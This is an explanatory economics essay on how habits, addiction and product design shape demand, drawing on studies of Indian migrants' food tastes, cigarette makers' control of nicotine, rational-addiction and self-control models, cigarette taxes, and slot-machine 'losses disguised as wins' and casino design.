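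Cohorts are harder to compare than migrants and their neighbours. Men who came of age in the 1990s grew up with beer, but their jobs, incomes and ideas of what was fashionable to drink also differed from those of other cohorts. They also tend to drink with men their own age. A man may order beer because his friends do, in which case the lasting habit is as much the group's as his own.

### Indian migrants who pay for familiar food

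The American and Russian studies don't measure how much people give up to satisfy the tastes they keep. A shopper who prefers a familiar coffee may give up very little. But in India in the 1980s, about two thirds of households ate less than the official standard for an adequate diet, so satisfying such tastes could mean giving up food they needed.

The relative price of rice and wheat was similar in the Indian states of Kerala and Punjab, yet people in Kerala ate 13 times as much rice as wheat, and people in Punjab ate 10 times as much wheat as rice. Atkin (2013), in *Trade, Tastes, and Nutrition in India*, explains such regional differences by habit formation across generations. Whatever grows well in a region is cheap there, so parents feed it to their children, who prefer it as adults and feed it to their own children.

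When a rice-growing region opens to trade, merchants ship rice out and its price rises there, while wheat becomes cheaper. People who didn't mind which grain they ate could switch to wheat and eat more, but people raised on rice are reluctant to switch, and their preferred food now costs more. The same happens with wheat in wheat-growing regions, so a forecast that ignores where tastes come from overstates the short-run gains in nutrition.

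In *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, Atkin (2016) measured how many calories people give up for such tastes, using Indian surveys from 1983 and 1987–88 that recorded purchases of 169 foods by 240,040 households. In about 6% of the households, the husband or the wife had moved from another state. The surveys covered about ten households in each village or city block, so Atkin could compare these migrant households with neighbours who faced almost the same prices. Migrant households got 1.6% fewer calories than neighbours with the same food budget and similar household circumstances.

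A gap that small could have many causes, so Atkin worked out where migrants' familiar food was poor value. He calculated how many calories one rupee would buy at the new village's prices, first if spent the way an average household in the migrant's old state divided its food budget, then the way locals did. For about a quarter of the migrant households, the home-state basket gave fewer calories. These households consumed 3.2% fewer calories than their neighbours, while the other migrants showed no clear shortfall. The quarter whose home tastes suited local prices best got 2.1% more calories than the locals. A general handicap of being a migrant wouldn't explain why the difference depended on how well home tastes suited local prices.

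The calorie shortfall was largest, at 7.2%, where both husband and wife had migrated and the foods they favoured from home were poor value. In the typical such household, each person consumed 2,156 calories a day. Atkin calculates that with their neighbours' tastes they would have consumed 2,317, and the share of households below the official standard would have fallen from 57% to 46%. The shortfall was still above 5% among those already badly underfed.

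Migrants did adapt, and their overall diet resembled their new state's more than their old one's. The average calorie shortfall disappeared when Atkin excluded everyone who had arrived within the past 20 years. Among the remaining migrants, those whose home food was poor value for money still got fewer calories than their neighbours. Tastes can also shift across a whole country, even if individuals keep their childhood tastes for decades. *Nutrition Transition and Changing Food Preferences in India* (Law, Fraser and Piracha, 2019) found that changing preferences have helped to move Indian diets away from traditional staples, with cereals becoming less important.

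### Taste, knowledge or convenience

All of this persistence might arise because the past has changed what people know, or how much effort a purchase takes, while their tastes have stayed the same. Someone who has bought the same coffee for years knows that it is good, but knows much less about the brand beside it. Finding out whether the other brand is as good takes time and perhaps a few bad cups, so staying with the familiar one can be sensible even for someone who isn't especially fond of it.

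The slow convergence in the American study is weaker evidence of taste than it looks. People learn about a product by trying it, and a shopper who is content with an old brand of coffee may not try the new one even in 20 years. The large immediate drop in the gap gives the taste explanation some support, since many movers must be buying the local favourite, but some may switch completely while others never try it.

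The Indian evidence is better on this point, because Atkin knew which spouse had migrated. Where only one had, the other already knew the local foods and prices, yet the shortfall in calories remained. Women usually bought and cooked the food, so if ignorance of local prices or recipes caused the shortfall, it should have been larger when the wife was the migrant. It was larger when the husband was, which makes more sense if men had more say over what the family ate and wanted the food they grew up with.

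Migrants also seem to have known what they gave up by eating food from home. Where that food was poor value for money, their diets leaned toward it only about half as strongly as elsewhere. People unaware of the local alternatives would have had no reason to hold back. Atkin allows that migrants may still have underestimated how the missing calories would affect their health. The calories they gave up measure the strength of their preference if they understood this effect, but may be a loss to them if they did not.

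I would put the Russian study somewhere in between. Russian men already knew vodka well, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the cohort differences, but the influence of friends is harder to rule out.

A more direct test for brands would be to give movers a free supply of the local favourite for a few months and then stop. If they had stayed loyal to their old brand because they didn't know the local one, many should keep buying the local one. If they go back to the old brand, they had some other reason for buying it. Putting the local brand within easier reach on the shelf would similarly test the effect of convenience.

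### What an early start is worth

Nobody planned most of these tastes. Rice farmers in Kerala were not trying to make their great-grandchildren dislike wheat, and Soviet officials did not restrict vodka to help the breweries. This fits Hayek's view that tastes come from surroundings no producer controls. But a supplier that happens to be there first still benefits from the habit, and one that understands this has a reason to pay to be first.

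The model from the American study can be used to estimate how much being first is worth. Suppose brand A has been alone in a market for so long that it makes up its customers' entire stock. A rival then arrives with an equally good product at the same price, and people with no history would divide their purchases evenly. A's old customers at first buy A 70% of the time (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100%). That is 20 points above an even split, and the lead shrinks by 3% a year. If the company values each year's profit about 5% less than the previous year's, the lead is worth as much as the profit on about 2.6 years of the customer's total purchases. A customer who spends $50 a year on the product, of which the company keeps $15, is worth about $39 more to A because A came first.

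A company could therefore profitably spend up to $39 per customer on free samples or low introductory prices, provided that the customer stays in the market for decades and that rivals would otherwise have entered at the same time. A rival that enters later faces a disadvantage of the same size. Simulations by Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that brand preferences create large barriers to entry and can explain why early brands often keep their lead. The barrier exists whether customers are fond of the old brand or merely used to it, although only fondness would be a change in taste.

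The timing also helps reconcile these long-lasting habits with the poor returns on television advertising for established brands. Most people who see these advertisements have bought the product, or its rival, for years. Spending that has little effect on them might have much more effect on someone who has not yet formed a habit, which gives companies a particular reason to pursue young customers.

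It is harder to say whether the customer loses. Someone who comes to prefer a new coffee at 40 can compare it with an earlier preference, but a child raised on rice had no earlier taste for rice or wheat by which to judge the result. We can only ask how the same person would have fared with a different upbringing. For Atkin's worst-placed migrants, the difference was about 160 calories a day, not counting whatever pleasure they took in eating familiar food.

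## Cigarettes: a product designed to create its own demand

Cigarette manufacturers can create demand through the design of the product as well as through advertising. Nicotine, the drug in tobacco, makes people who have smoked want to smoke again and makes stopping unpleasant, and manufacturers can influence how much of it reaches the smoker. By contrast, nobody set out to make Keralites fond of rice, and Americans who moved to another state could give up their old coffee without feeling ill.

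### What a court found about nicotine

In 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette manufacturers under civil racketeering law, alleging that they had misled Americans for decades about the dangers of smoking. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who tried the case without a jury, ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the companies had broken the law and would probably go on doing so. According to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*, she did not find Liggett liable. An appeals court upheld her findings in part and vacated or sent back other parts, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear further appeals, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

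In passages quoted by CNNMoney (2006), Kessler found that the cigarette companies knew nicotine was addictive but publicly denied it. She also found that they controlled how much nicotine their cigarettes delivered, and worked to ensure that every cigarette delivered enough "to create and sustain addiction". In a 1963 memo, Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug.

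The dose of nicotine a smoker gets depends on the cigarette's design as well as the amount of nicotine in the tobacco. The court order, reproduced by Public Citizen, required the companies to publish corrections on five topics, including cigarette design. The correction on design said that manufacturers chose filters and paper to increase the nicotine a smoker takes in, added ammonia to make the smoke taste less harsh, and controlled the physical and chemical make-up of the tobacco blend. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* recounts that the corrections ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals.

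Kessler also found that the companies had distorted the truth about "light" cigarettes to discourage smokers from quitting. A worried smoker who might have quit could switch to a light brand instead and still get much the same dose of nicotine by taking deeper puffs.

The companies broke the law by deceiving people about their cigarettes, not by making the cigarettes addictive. The findings are good evidence of what the companies were trying to do, but they don't establish how many more cigarettes people smoked because of the design, since cigarettes made with unaltered tobacco would also have been addictive.

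In his reply to Galbraith, Hayek thought that consumers were protected because rival producers pull them in different directions. But a smoker who switches brands gets nicotine from both, so competition between brands does little to weaken the habit.

### A stock of past smoking

A product that makes people want more of it may still leave them better off, as literature does. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions usually result from a consistent plan made by someone who looks ahead. Their model starts with a stock of past consumption, like the one behind the movers' loyalty to their old brands, except that in this case it raises consumption of the product as a whole and can damage the consumer. In yearly steps, the stock follows

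stock next year = (1 − d) × stock this year + consumption this year,

where d is the share of the stock that wears off in a year. Becker and Murphy wrote the equation in continuous time and added a term for money people spend on reducing the stock, which this version leaves out.

A larger stock makes the next cigarette more desirable but lowers the smoker's general wellbeing. The smoker knows both facts. She therefore treats the cost of a cigarette as its price plus the value of the harm it will do later, and smokes only if the pleasure is worth that full cost. If prices stay constant and her satisfaction takes a simple mathematical form, her consumption is a fixed amount plus a fraction of the stock. For example, suppose three quarters of the stock wears off each year and

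cigarettes a day = 4 + 0.5 × stock.

| Year | Stock at the start | Cigarettes a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9.25 | 8.6 |
| Long run | 16 | 12 |

She triples her smoking even though neither the price nor her character has changed. Becker and Murphy would say her tastes haven't changed either, because her underlying preferences always included the effect of past smoking. But on a given day, she wants a cigarette much more than she used to.

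The stock also delays the effect of a price rise. If a higher price lowers the fixed amount in the formula from 4 to 3, a settled smoker at first cuts down from 12 cigarettes a day to 11. Smoking less shrinks the stock, which reduces her smoking further until she settles at 9. A study that followed her for only a year would miss most of the response.

Sometimes the pull of the stock is stronger than the rate at which it wears off. This creates a tipping point, above which consumption climbs and below which it falls to zero. Becker and Murphy used this to explain why few people smoke just a little and why people tend to end strong addictions abruptly. The tipping point also means that a temporary push can have a permanent effect. Their examples are teenage peer pressure and the stress of fighting in Vietnam, but a period of free cigarettes could work the same way.

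As evidence that smokers look ahead, Becker and Murphy cited an estimate that information about health risks that began to emerge in the late 1950s had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34% by 1975. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, even though the damage to their health was decades away.

Still, a smoker can plan well only if she knows all the harms of smoking, including addiction, and the court found that the companies spent those same decades disputing them. Someone who reasons exactly as the model describes, but believes the companies' claim that nicotine isn't addictive, will start smoking too readily. Her purchases will then reflect what she would have wanted if nicotine weren't addictive.

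### Why the first packs may be cheap

The stock gives a seller a reason to charge less at first and more later. Suppose a company is the only seller, each pack costs $1 to make, and there are two periods. In the first, customers buy 10 packs minus one for every dollar of the price. In the second they do the same, except that each pack they bought earlier adds half a pack to their demand:

packs in period 1 = 10 − first price

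packs in period 2 = 10 + 0.5 × packs in period 1 − second price.

If the company considered only the first period, it would charge $5.50 and sell 4.5 packs. But each extra pack it sells now will let it sell half a pack more later. If it earns $6 on a pack in the second period, that half pack is worth $3. A pack that costs $1 to make therefore has an effective cost of minus $2, and the most profitable first-period price falls to $4. The company sells 6 packs in the first period, then raises the price to $7 and sells another 6.

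The smokers in this calculation consider only the current price. Becker and Murphy's smokers would also foresee the later price of $7 and the damage to their health. Suppose each pack smoked in the first period does $3.75 worth of damage. It also makes each later pack worth 50 cents more to the smoker, or $3 over the 6 packs she will buy later. Together, these effects make an early pack worth 75 cents less to her, so she will still buy 6 packs in the first period only if the price is $3.25 instead of $4.

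| | First price | Packs | Second price | Packs | Company's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company ignores the second period | $5.50 | 4.5 | $6.63 | 5.6 | $51.89 |
| Company looks ahead, smokers do not | $4.00 | 6 | $7.00 | 6 | $54.00 |
| Both look ahead | $3.25 | 6 | $7.00 | 6 | $49.50 |

The first price is low whether or not smokers look ahead. Smokers who don't look ahead see a bargain and acquire a habit without considering the consequences, while those who do look ahead insist on the low price as compensation. It would be hard to tell from prices alone which kind of customer the company had. If the habit were twice as strong, so that each early pack added a whole pack to later demand, a company whose customers didn't look ahead would sell the first packs at cost. If the habit were even stronger, it would sell them at a loss.

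Shops charge first-time smokers and smokers of 30 years the same for a pack, so an actual cigarette company needs free samples or coupons to give new customers a lower price. It also has rivals, so it will recover the cost of the cheap first packs only if the people it recruits stay loyal to its brand. A company selling mostly to established smokers has more reason to raise its price. Research by Mark Showalter suggests the same, finding that a tobacco manufacturer with few rivals, whose customers respond little to price, will raise its price when consumption declines.

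### Smokers who cannot keep to their plans

Becker and Murphy's smoker may regret the harm, but when the time comes she does what she planned. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, kept the stock and the foresight but dropped the assumption that people carry out their plans. Their smokers have a self-control problem, meaning that they smoke more when the moment comes than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. They value a stretch of life as

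satisfaction now + β × (δ × satisfaction next month + δ² × satisfaction the month after + …).

The factor δ represents ordinary patience, which Becker and Murphy's smokers also have. The additional factor β, which is below 1, reduces the weight of everything in the future.

Suppose a cigarette gives pleasure worth 95 cents and does harm worth $1 a month later. If β is 0.9 and δ is 1, the smoker counts the harm as 90 cents today, so she smokes. But when she considers a cigarette for next month, both the pleasure and the harm lie in the future, so she reduces both by a tenth, to 85.5 and 90 cents, and decides not to smoke it. When next month comes, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full again, so she smokes.

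Some people know they have this problem. The economists call them sophisticated, and call those who expect to keep their resolutions naive. Self-reports from American high school seniors suggest that many smokers are naive. Among the seniors who smoked, 56% expected to have stopped five years later, but only 31% had. Those who smoked more than a pack a day were no more likely to stop if they had expected to. Of those who had expected to stop, 74% were still smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue.

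### The same response to future prices

Economists had taken smokers' response to future prices as support for rational addiction. If cigarettes will be expensive next year, a strong craving then will be expensive to satisfy, so a smoker who looks ahead cuts down now. But a smoker who knows she has a self-control problem has the same reason to cut down, because she also knows that smoking today will make her want to smoke tomorrow.

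The earlier studies also had a practical weakness. They tested whether people smoked less in the year before a price rise, but legislatures passed only 8 of the 160 state tax increases between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. Gruber and Köszegi instead looked at the months between when a tax increase passed and when it took effect. They measured smoking using American birth records, which covered about 4 million births a year and included how much each mother smoked.

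Mothers smoked less after a legislature passed a cigarette tax increase, even before it took effect. An increase that would raise the price by 10% cut their smoking by about 1.8% during that time. Cigarette sales rose over the same months because people stocked up. When California announced a large increase in November 1988, monthly sales rose from 6.7 packs per person to 8.7 in December, then fell to about 6 after the tax took effect. Researchers who looked only at sales could have mistaken the hoarding for an increase in smoking.

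New mothers are an unusual group, and some may have under-reported their smoking. But the result is strong evidence against the view that smokers never look ahead. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, an earlier test of Becker and Murphy's model, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others, so the average may hide large differences between groups. Gruber and Köszegi could not tell from the birth records whether smokers keep to their plans. The two models predict different responses to taxes one and two months ahead, but the researchers' estimates were too imprecise to compare those responses.

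### Whether a tax can help the smoker

The models differ sharply on whether a tax helps the smoker. The smoker who gets 95 cents of pleasure and $1 of harm from a cigarette smokes it because she counts the harm as only 90 cents. A 10-cent tax lowers the cigarette's value to her to 85 cents, so she doesn't smoke it. By the standard she would have used in advance, she is 5 cents better off. A second smoker has no self-control problem and gets $1.05 of pleasure for the same $1 of harm. The tax stops her too, but it leaves her 5 cents worse off. Both smoked before the tax and neither smokes after it, so their purchases alone cannot show which of them it helped.

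If smoking less would make Becker and Murphy's smoker better off, she could do it without a tax, so the only reason to tax her is the harm her smoking does to other people. For Gruber and Köszegi's smoker, the harm to herself is also a reason. Using Cutler and colleagues' (2000) estimate that smokers die 6.1 years early on average, Gruber and Köszegi calculated that the lost life costs $30.45 a pack, roughly 100 times the usual estimates of the cost to others. Even with β at 0.9, which they considered a mild self-control problem, the best tax based only on the smoker's harm to herself was at least about a dollar a pack.

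That figure depends on the value they put on a year of life, and on a comparison between smokers and non-smokers, who differ in other ways too. It also depends on judging by the preferences a person has when planning ahead. A critic could ask why those should outrank her preferences while smoking. Gruber and Köszegi have a good answer for a small tax, because the smoker gains at every age, even judged by her preferences at the time. She loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less today, because she was close to indifferent about the last cigarette, and knowing that she will smoke less in future is a real benefit to her now.

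Gruber and Köszegi doubt that companies can meet smokers' demand for help with self-control, because other companies profit from undoing that help. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could sell a drug to relieve the pain, and smokers who had bought the injection would soon want the drug.

### Cigarette taxes and reported happiness

Smoking behaviour could not settle the matter, so Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, examined people's reports of their own happiness. They matched answers from American surveys going back to 1973 and Canadian ones going back to 1985 to the cigarette tax in each state or province. A state might raise its tax during a boom, so a rise in happiness after a tax increase would not show that the tax caused it. They therefore compared people they predicted to be smokers with other people in the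 same place, because a boom that cheered everyone equally would not affect the comparison.

In both countries, likely smokers became happier relative to others when cigarette taxes rose. The Canadian data covered 100,663 people, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Gruber & Mullainathan (2006): study CA 1985*. They chose one of four answers, from very unhappy to very happy. In Gruber and Mullainathan's journal version, published in 2005, the pattern appeared for cigarette taxes but not for other excise taxes. This makes it less likely that likely smokers became happier because of something else that states did when they raised taxes in general.

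The result favours the self-control model, but it has limits. Likely smokers include people who don't smoke, so the study can't distinguish people who quit from those who kept smoking and paid more. Some committed smokers may have been worse off even though likely smokers gained on average. Gruber and Mullainathan called the effects surprisingly large, and they may partly reflect something else, such as a local change that helped poorer people in the same years.

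A rational addict might also report being happier some years after a tax increase because she would have smoked less in the meantime, even though the tax had made her worse off over her lifetime. Gruber and Mullainathan examined this explanation and concluded that it did not fit their findings.

Not every theory of weak self-control predicts a gain from a tax. In one, a tempted person ignores the price, so a tax only costs her money. Naive smokers expect to keep their resolutions without help, so they would see a tax as a pure loss when it was introduced, even if it later helped them to stop.

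### What the purchase of a pack shows

Economists often take a purchase as evidence that the buyer expects to be better off with the product than without it. This can be true of every pack a smoker buys even if smoking has made her worse off. Suppose she rated her days at 10 before she ever smoked, and after some years of smoking she rates a day without cigarettes at 4 and a day with them at 9. She will pay up to 5 for a day's cigarettes because they are worth that much to her, but most of that value is relief from a condition that earlier packs created. Even before paying, she is worse off than when she didn't smoke.

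Becker and Murphy can accept these numbers and reply that she foresaw the decline and judged the early pleasures worth it, as someone might enjoy an expensive holiday and spend the next year paying off the debt. They also argued that many people become addicted because something else has made them unhappy, and that these people would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming.

Smokers' statements are evidence against this reply. In the early 1990s, eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit. Of 46 million smokers, 38 million had tried, and the average smoker tried about once every eight and a half months. More than half of serious attempts failed within a week. When Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia in 2002, about nine in ten agreed that they would not have started smoking if they could live their lives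 again.

These statements have more than one explanation. Smokers can say they want to quit without committing to anything, and may only mean that they wish cigarettes were harmless. Someone who has had the pleasure and now suffers the harm can regret smoking without having been wrong to smoke. And failed attempts may be sensible experiments, since smokers cannot know how hard it will be to quit until they try. Gruber and Köszegi acknowledge the last point, but find it implausible that people would learn so slowly from so many attempts.

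Smokers' efforts to restrain themselves are more telling, because they carry penalties. People bet with friends that they will stop, or announce it widely so that failure will embarrass them. In one experiment, smokers tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette above a daily limit. A smoker who reliably carries out her plans may want a nicotine patch, because it makes abstaining easier, but she has reason to make smoking more unpleasant for herself only if she expects to break her resolution. Some people may knowingly trade health for pleasure, but it is hard to believe that most of those who keep trying to quit are doing so.

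A smoker who wants to quit already has the resulting tastes, including the craving, and still objects to what she buys. Her conflict therefore differs from the one between original and resulting tastes. A company that judged its success by packs sold would count her as a satisfied customer each time she tried to quit and failed. In a passage quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Kessler found that the companies' deception served to raise revenue by recruiting new smokers, most of them under 18, and by keeping existing smokers from quitting. People's phone use shows a similar gap between use and approval, without a drug to explain it.

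### The proposed limit on nicotine

A tax discourages smoking but does not change the addictive dose of nicotine in each cigarette. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed limiting that dose to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, a small fraction of what ordinary cigarettes contain. In terms of the stock equation, a new smoker would still add to her stock of past consumption each day, but each cigarette would do much less to make her want another. People who already smoke would lose a product they crave, and some might turn to other sources of nicotine or to illegal cigarettes. The case for the limit is therefore stronger for people who have not started smoking and have no craving to satisfy.

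It is unclear whether the FDA still intends to adopt the limit, and manufacturers do not have to comply unless the agency makes the proposal final. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reports that the agency has since loosened its regulation of new vapes and nicotine pouches, which could bring hundreds more of them to market. However, Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Proposes Rule to Detain Potentially Violative Tobacco Products* (2026) describes a plan to let the agency hold suspect tobacco products for up to 30 days, including products that lack the required authorisation. This would help the FDA enforce its existing rules, but would not lower the nicotine in legally sold cigarettes.

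## Slot machines: the feeling of winning at less than the cost of a win

A slot machine's maker controls what each press of the button delivers, much as a cigarette maker controls how much nicotine reaches the smoker. The maker programs the odds, the size of the prizes, and the sounds and lights that go with them. Prizes cost the machine's owner money and sounds cost almost nothing, so the owner gains if players respond to the sounds as they would to a prize.

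### How a multi-line machine works

On an old three-reel machine, the player bet on whether matching symbols would stop on a single line. A modern video machine typically shows five reels with 9, 15, 20 or more lines running across them, some straight and some zigzag, and the player can bet on all of them at once. When the player presses the button, the latest numbers from a random number generator determine where the reels will stop. The reels then appear to spin for about five seconds, though the outcome can no longer change. The odds and prizes set the payback percentage, the share of all stakes that the machine returns to players in the long run.

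Suppose a player bets one credit on each of 20 lines, and two of the lines pay 4 credits each. The player has lost 12 credits, but the machine still flashes the matching symbols, counts up the 8 credits and plays winning music. After a spin that pays nothing, it goes quiet. Researchers call a payout like this, smaller than the stake but presented as a prize, a loss disguised as a win. *The maximum rewards at the minimum price* (Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from a commercial game called Money Storm, in which a player stakes 40 cents and gets the full celebration for a payout of 36.

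They also designed a miniature machine with 36 equally likely outcomes. Each of its five lines pays on 4 of the 36 and returns 33 credits for every 36 staked, a payback of 91.7%, which is about typical for North America. The table uses their outcomes to compare two ways of staking five credits a spin, assuming the machine allows all five credits on one line.

| 36 spins at 5 credits each | All on one line | Spread over five lines |
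| --- | --- | --- |
| Credits staked | 180 | 180 |
| Credits returned | 165 | 165 |
| Spins with winning sounds and lights | 4 | 18 |
| Spins that return more than the stake | 4 | 5 |
| Average payout per spin with winning sounds | 41 | 9 |

The player loses 15 credits either way, but spreading the bet adds one real win and 13 disguised losses. The owner pays out the same prize money for more than four times as many celebrations.

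Some players may like this for good reasons. In an experiment that Harrigan and colleagues cite, 83% of participants preferred a machine with frequent small payouts to one with larger but rarer ones. Someone who wants $20 to last all evening has reason to prefer small, frequent prizes, because they make the money less likely to run out early. But that is a reason to spread the bets, and it would still hold if the machine stayed quiet when the player lost money.

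### What players feel and remember

For *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (2010), Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues obtained the design documents for a game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania. A player who bets on one line never gets a disguised loss, but with all 15 lines in play, 18.4% of spins are disguised losses and only 14.2% are real wins.

The researchers recruited 46 students who had not played slot machines in the past year. They gave each student $200 to play at $3.75 a spin on all 15 lines, and measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and is a common sign of arousal. Among the 40 students with usable readings, skin conductance responses to disguised losses and real wins were similar, and both were larger than the response to ordinary losses. Heart rate, however, slowed more after real wins than after either kind of loss, so the students'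 physical response to disguised losses only partly matched their response to wins. The students were not risking their own money, although they could earn up to $20 extra by doing well.

Other experiments tested what players remember. In *Misinterpreting 'winning' in multiline slot machine games*, 47 novices played 200 spins and then estimated how often they had won. Those who had seen more disguised losses gave higher estimates. Dixon and colleagues later tested how much the sounds contribute by studying 96 gamblers, according to the University of Waterloo's *What does winning sound like to you?* The players won 28 times on average. *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* (2013) reports that they estimated 33 wins with the sound off and 36 with it on. Most of the overestimate was therefore present even without sound, presumably because the lights and the rising credit count were enough to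 suggest a win.

*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 11 studies of disguised losses. Five reported that players overestimated their wins. The physical evidence was less consistent, since one of three studies found no effect on skin conductance and the heart-rate results conflicted. Nine of the studies were Canadian, and the reviewers work at the same university as Dixon, so there has been little independent replication. The review also found that players preferred multi-line games and paused longer after disguised losses. Neither result shows that the disguise makes people lose more money, and the evidence that misremembering wins keeps people playing is weaker than the evidence that they misremember them.

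Changing the sound can partly undo the effect. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, used a simulator that played a negative sound after both ordinary and disguised losses. Judging by how long they waited before the next spin, players treated disguised losses more like ordinary losses. Players also gave lower estimates of how often they had won, but only under some conditions. This suggests that disguised losses work at least partly by misleading players about the game, which can happen without any change in their tastes.

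A near miss, in which two jackpot symbols land on the line and the third stops just above or below it, pays nothing. Makers can program the reels to produce near misses more often than chance would. Most studies in the review by Barton and colleagues found that near misses raised skin conductance, but their effect on play was less clear. Three studies found that near misses lengthened sessions, while three others found no effect on how many times people gambled.

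### Designing for time on device

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied gamblers and game designers in Las Vegas between 1992 and 2007. Her *Addiction by Design* (Schüll, 2012) describes an industry that openly aimed to increase "time on device", the time a player spends at a machine. Designers also knew about disguised losses. In an interview published in *Digital Gambling* (Schüll, 2005), one designer told her that players feel they are winning all the time while they repeatedly put in 25 and get 15 back.

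A casino's income from a machine depends on how long people play, how fast they play, how much they stake and what share the machine keeps. Replacing the handle with a button could double the speed of play from 300 to 600 games an hour, and experienced players reach 900. At 40 cents a game and a payback of 91.7%, a player loses an average of $10 an hour at 300 games, $20 at 600 and $30 at 900. Makers also designed seats that don't cut off circulation in the legs, and added banknote slots so that players don't have to stop to insert coins. One company's video poker machine dealt cards faster to people who played faster.

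In 2005, Sharpe and colleagues tested slot machines with slower reels, limits on the banknotes they accepted, and a maximum bet of $1 instead of $10. Harrigan and colleagues report that only the lower maximum bet seemed likely to reduce harm.

Casinos learned what worked from records of play. In *The Touch-point Collective*, an article drawn from her book, Schüll reports that nearly 70% of American casino patrons used loyalty cards, which recorded every bet, every win and loss, and how fast the player pressed the button. One casino's data showed that at the same time each evening, women under 30 moved from one side of a popular bank of machines to the other, and men over 50 took the seats the women had left. Managers found that the men were coming out of a nearby show and pestering the women, so they set up a protected area with the machines the women liked. Profits rose above their previous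 level. The women got a better place to play, but the casino also got more of their money, so the rise in profit alone can't show whether the women were better off.

A designer can make a machine more addictive without intending to. The director of responsible gambling at International Gaming Technology, a large manufacturer, told Schüll in the company's defence that its designers did not think about addiction, only about beating competitors and creating the most revenue. But if addicted players bring in more money, a company that keeps its highest-earning designs will tend to select the addictive ones.

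Schüll's interviews also suggest that some players' tastes change. Mollie, a hotel worker who had gambled away whole paychecks in two days, said that winning had excited her at first. As she played more, she understood her chances better but found it harder to stop. By the time Schüll met her, she put her winnings back into the machine and played to stay in "the zone", a trance in which nothing else mattered. Disguised losses may still keep someone like Mollie playing longer, because they return credits without breaking the rhythm, but explaining the odds to her would not help much. Schüll found many of her interviewees through Gamblers Anonymous and a clinic, so the interviews show what machine gambling can do to people but not how often it does.

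### Where the revenue comes from

Researchers use surveys to estimate the share of gambling revenue that comes from problem gamblers. They ask people about symptoms such as failed attempts to stop or lying about losses, classify those who score above a threshold as problem gamblers, and compare this group's spending with total spending. In 1999 Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, classified about 2.1% of adults as problem gamblers this way. It calculated that they each lost about 12,000 Australian dollars a year, compared with just under 650 for other gamblers, and provided around a third of the industry's revenue.

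These figures are consistent if about one gambler in 38 has a gambling problem. In a group of 38, that person loses $12,000 and the other 37 lose about $24,000 in total, so the problem gambler accounts for a third of the losses.

The share is probably higher for machines alone. The Productivity Commission's 2010 inquiry estimated that 4% of Australian adults played machines at least weekly and that around 15% of these regular players were problem gamblers. These problem gamblers made up about 0.6% of adults but accounted for roughly 40% of spending on machines. Harrigan (2010) put the share at 60% for slot machines in Ontario, and Schüll gives a range of 30% to 60% for gambling revenue as a whole.

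The range is wide partly because researchers define problem gambling differently. The estimates also rely on gamblers' own reports, and people who remember more wins than they had may well underestimate their losses. If problem gamblers underestimate their losses by more than other gamblers do, the surveys understate their share.

The gambling industry replies that most customers are buying entertainment they can afford. In a 2010 paper that Schüll quotes, the American Gaming Association, the casinos' lobby group, argued that the problem lies in individuals, not in the machines. Most players do gamble only occasionally. According to the City of Greater Dandenong's *Gambling Trends and Impacts*, 71% of people who played machines in the Australian state of Victoria in 2023 did so less than once a month, and about a tenth played weekly.

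The industry is right about most of its customers, and by most estimates more than half of its revenue comes from people without a gambling problem. But it also depends heavily on problem gamblers. If the one problem gambler among the 38 cut their losses to the ordinary $650, the group's losses would fall by 31%. If that person lost 5% more, the industry would take in an extra $600, almost as much as another ordinary gambler loses in a year. A company that judges its machines by revenue therefore has a strong reason to keep features that appeal to the people they harm.

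The concentration of revenue doesn't prove that machines cause addiction. Schüll cites research in which regular players of video machines, even those who had gambled in other ways without trouble, became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. But these people chose to play the machines, and some may have done so because they were already in difficulty. Machines seem to attract more people with depression than other forms of gambling do.

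### Betting apps

Sports betting has expanded in the United States since the Supreme Court overturned a federal ban in 2018. Americans bet over $120 billion on sports in 2023, and the betting companies kept about $11 billion of it, according to Baker, Pisciotta and colleagues. *The Consequences of America's Big Bet on Sports Gambling*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises their finding that legal online betting raised credit card balances and overdrafts among households with little in savings. Gambling households also spent more on cable television, entertainment and dining out, so betting seems to have increased demand for things that go with watching sport.

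Other research suggests that the burden falls unevenly. The University of Michigan (2026) reports that bettors with below-median savings, past overdrafts and more debt spend twice as large a share of their income on sports gambling as better-off bettors. In a study described in Washington Monthly's *The App Always Wins* (2024), 43% of bettors exceeded a guideline of 1% of monthly income. The guideline is strict, since someone who earns $5,000 a month would exceed it by betting $51, so exceeding it does not show that a bettor was in trouble. More than half stayed within it, as the industry would expect.

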